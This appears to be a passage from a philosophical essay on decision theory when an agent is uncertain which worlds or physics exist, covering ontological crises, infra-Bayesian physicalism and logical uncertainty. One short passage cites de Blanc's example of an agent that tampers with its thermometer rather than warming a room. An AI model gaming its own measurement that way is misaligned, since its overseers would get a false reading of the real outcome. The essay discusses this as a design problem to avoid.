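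The opponent was also unsure how to count copies within one world. Is running two identical simulations of a person at the same time different from running one? If so, what happens when someone gradually pulls apart two matching circuit boards that run as one? A measure on physical states doesn't answer these questions until we know how many people those states contain.

Another objection is that there is a fact about which worlds exist. If B is not real, nobody there suffers the loss of 40, and Clara gives up a gain in A for nothing. But she may not know whether B is real. On the mainstream reading, exactly one of A and B exists, and her weights are credences of 0.7 and 0.3 about which one it is. The table stays the same and she still chooses Y. Likewise, an ordinary physicist who has to act before she knows the correct laws cannot use them as her framework.

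Almost everyone should be able to accept the conclusion in this weak form. The readings differ once Clara learns that she is in A. If only one world exists, she can now ignore B. If both exist and people in B will suffer because of what she does in A, she has a reason to keep taking them into account. What exists can therefore matter a great deal to her choice, so it is hard to treat existence as just another name for concern.

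A commenter on Garrabrant's dialogue, who described himself as "old-school", raised a version of this objection. He thought there was a fact about what the multiverse contains, and that with better mathematics, Garrabrant would find more things to care about. Garrabrant granted that his finite mind could consider only a small piece of the multiverse. He was sad about this, but he saw a big difference between a limit on his own concern and a limit built into the universe.

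Another commenter replied with a dilemma based on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. If Garrabrant accepts new mathematics by a consistent standard, we can construct a stronger mathematics that he could never accept. If what he accepts depends on what he hears first, a bad teacher could mislead him. The commenter then asked whether Garrabrant could be misled at all on his own view. If he could, there must be some truth about mathematics that his concern doesn't determine. A believer in caring weights may therefore need mathematics as a foundation, even if they can do without our physics.

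### Values that belong to one physics

Even if B exists, Clara's values may not apply there. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a related problem. He imagined an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it would then no longer know which states meet its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it changes.

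The agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own observations, which it can describe the same way under any physics. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually want it to change the world. An agent that values a thermometer reading, for example, might find it easier to tamper with the thermometer than to warm the room.

He proposed translating the goal instead. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives a probability to each state t in the old one. The new utility of s is then

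U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over the old states t

To find the map, a computer also looks for a second map in the opposite direction. Translating a state from one model into the other, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should lose little accuracy. Both models should also predict similar observations. The computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

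De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and matched the middle position about equally with the two old positions between the ends. The right-hand end therefore got a utility of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect.

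The method translates other goals less accurately. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give that position a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The agent would then count the middle as half a success, a preference nobody gave it. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

The method also relies on the old and new models resembling each other, which de Blanc expected because they describe the same reality. Clara can't assume this, because A and B are different realities. If she wants to keep a room at 20 degrees and B contains nothing like temperature, the entry for B in her table should be blank, not −40.

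Not all values are this closely tied to a theory of matter. People cared about pain before they knew about atoms, and still cared about it after physicists developed quantum mechanics. Dai suggests in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that people mostly keep their old picture of the world and their old values, and add rules of thumb for when to use the new physics. This shows that values can survive a change of theory about one world, but they may not apply in a world where the old picture was never roughly true.

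A contributor to the LessWrong exchange *Why does the universe that we live in look like a giant computer?* tried to define preference without reference to physics. He treated an agent as a program on an ordinary computer and its preference as a ranking of the ways the program could behave. One could then place the program in any convenient mathematical structure and restate the ranking as a ranking of what happens there, without asking whether that structure was the real world. Another contributor objected that his own preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality. He thought reality was all possible mathematical structures, but he wouldn't know what he wanted until he knew exactly what that meant.

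The objection applies to Clara too. We can rank her two possible behaviours, X and Y, without mentioning physics, but we got that ranking from the 10 and the −40. Without knowing what she valued in A and B, we would have had no basis for putting Y above X.

### Finding a procedure in a physical world

The premise that a procedure occurs in other worlds also assumes that we can tell where it occurs. If we interpret a rock's states generously enough, we could count even the rock as running Clara's procedure. We need a stricter rule, and it has to connect computation with physics.

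Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers a mathematical theory of this connection. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with agents that cannot assume their hypotheses include the true environment, as Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Such an agent uses a set of probability functions instead of one, and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set.

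Standard theories of learning separate the agent from its environment and describe the world through the agent's observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel object that physics contains no such boundary, so these theories need extra "bridge rules" to connect, say, a quantum state with the pixels of the agent's camera. These theories also make some absurd hypotheses look simple. An agent should not doubt its physics because someone has thrown a towel over its camera, yet "when every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short description in terms of pixels. The description becomes very long in terms of fundamental physics, because it has to specify the camera atom by atom.

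A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory instead covers both what every relevant program would output and what state the physical world is in. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about programs the physical world reflects. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the state of the world is compatible with only one answer, the world has carried out the calculation, perhaps because somebody used a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a grid. If it is compatible with several answers, nothing in the world depends on which is correct.

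Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two probability distributions differ by 0.7, which leaves an overlap of 0.3. Under the bridge transform, the probability that the world is not running the program is then at most 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be on for either output, the limit would be 1, because the lamp would be no evidence that anything was running the program.

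The theory needs the agent to be uncertain about a program's output in a way that a single probability function cannot express. If the hypothesis were an ordinary Bayesian one, Kosoy and Appel's transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy's example in the discussion is that the universe would always count as running 2 + 2.

Kosoy and Appel also define an agent's values over computations, which gives them an answer to ontological crises. To describe an agent that wants diamonds, we choose a theory of physics in which diamonds make sense and write programs that simulate it. For the agent's purposes, a world contains diamonds to the extent that it runs the parts of those simulations in which diamonds appear, even if its own laws are quite different. Kosoy and Appel suggest treating human values similarly, using a theory of people that is implicit in our brains.

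This would let Clara fill in the blank entry for B, but it changes what some values are about. A computer in B that simulated our physics in enough detail would count as containing diamonds, though a jeweller might want actual stones. The approach seems more natural for pain or friendship, if these depend on how a mind works and not on what it is made of.

The original theory also restricts what an agent can value. Its bridge transform can establish that a world is running some programs, but can never rule out that it is running others too, so an agent must regard additional computations as harmless or beneficial. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, and it must rank seeing neither as worst and seeing both as best. More generally, no world can be worse than an empty one, so Clara could not prefer an empty B to one containing a great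 deal of misery. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that human preferences appear to break this rule.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by revising the transform to start from the possibilities in which the world runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but expected it to interfere with learning, because a more detailed description of the world would no longer always narrow down which programs the world runs.

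Another question is whether "this world is running that program" is an objective fact. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, if a hypothesis includes some mathematical fact, the bridge transform treats the world as reflecting that fact, so the answer seems to depend on what an agent knows. They reply that an agent who has learned the hypothesis is part of the physical world, so the world then reflects the fact, and another agent who knows this should agree. They leave open whether this makes the answer objective.

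The theory partly supports the numbered argument and partly weakens it. The set of physical states can differ from one hypothesis to another, and the agent discards it after working out which computations are running, so no particular physics is basic. But the agent cannot skip the physical step. If Clara thinks B runs her procedure only with probability r, and that otherwise her choice makes no difference there, X is worth 7 − 12r, and she should choose it whenever r is below about 0.58. To count the loss in B, she first needs some account of when a physical world runs a procedure.

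### An unknown digit of pi

Some of the situations an agent takes into account when she chooses don't correspond to any possible world. A commenter on LessWrong proposed that you care about a hypothetical situation if you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to stop your loved ones from dying in it. You would pay a penny to save them if some remote, uncalculated digit of pi is even, and another to save them if it is odd, although you know that one of these hypotheses is logically impossible.

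The commenter concluded that care is a more natural starting point for decision theory than existence. An agent with limited time to think should not use a theory that ignores either hypothesis just because that hypothesis might turn out to be contradictory. The person he was talking to thought they could each keep their own interpretation and reach the same conclusions.

That is true of the two pennies, since someone with a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis would also pay them. But the case shows that physics and a list of possible worlds are both too narrow a framework for choice, because no possible world has the wrong digit of pi, whatever its laws. The weights have to apply to anything the agent has not yet ruled out. Kosoy and Appel's theory allows for this because it includes imaginary assignments of outputs to programs, and most of these assignments get some outputs wrong.

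The case is awkward for the caring reading. Dai and Garrabrant could say that a weight measures concern for a world that is as real as any other, but half of the concern about the digit isn't for any such world. Another LessWrong contributor worried about whether, if priors are really utilities, something is logically impossible only because we don't care about worlds where it happens, and whether people in impossible worlds regard our world as the impossible one because their values differ from ours.

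A defender can answer that care determines only whether to spend the penny, while a calculation determines the digit. If the calculation shows that the digit is even, she can also explain why you then stop paying for the odd case, because nothing you do after getting that answer would help in a situation where you had got the other one. We explained the farmer and his barometer the same way. But the farmer could at least believe that the other worlds were real. Here it is much simpler to say that you were uncertain about the digit and have now found it out.

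### Choosing when most influence is local

If nearly all of an agent's influence is on worlds like ours, she can reject physics as a framework and still rely on it for almost every decision. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the similar point that agents following its theory concentrate on the hypotheses under which they have influence. Matolcsi also ended up acting mostly for the sake of simple worlds, although he gave them only 0.1 per cent of his concern.

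Suppose Clara keeps a weight of 0.3 on B, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that her choice affects anything there. X is now worth 7 − 0.12 = 6.88, so she chooses it, as she would if she counted only A. She has good reason to study A's physics, because she would change her mind if she discovered that X does harm there. B's physics would matter only if she learned from it that the loss there could be greater than about 2,300. If there is no limit on such losses, a very unlikely influence on B could still outweigh everything she knows about A.

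Other worlds can also matter when little is at stake in this one. If X would gain Clara only 0.1 in A, it would be worth 0.07 − 0.12 = −0.05, and she should choose Y. But to conclude this, she has to know that X is bad for B. If, for all she knows, X is as likely to bring a gain of 40 there as a loss of 40, B adds nothing to the total and she can choose based on what happens in A.
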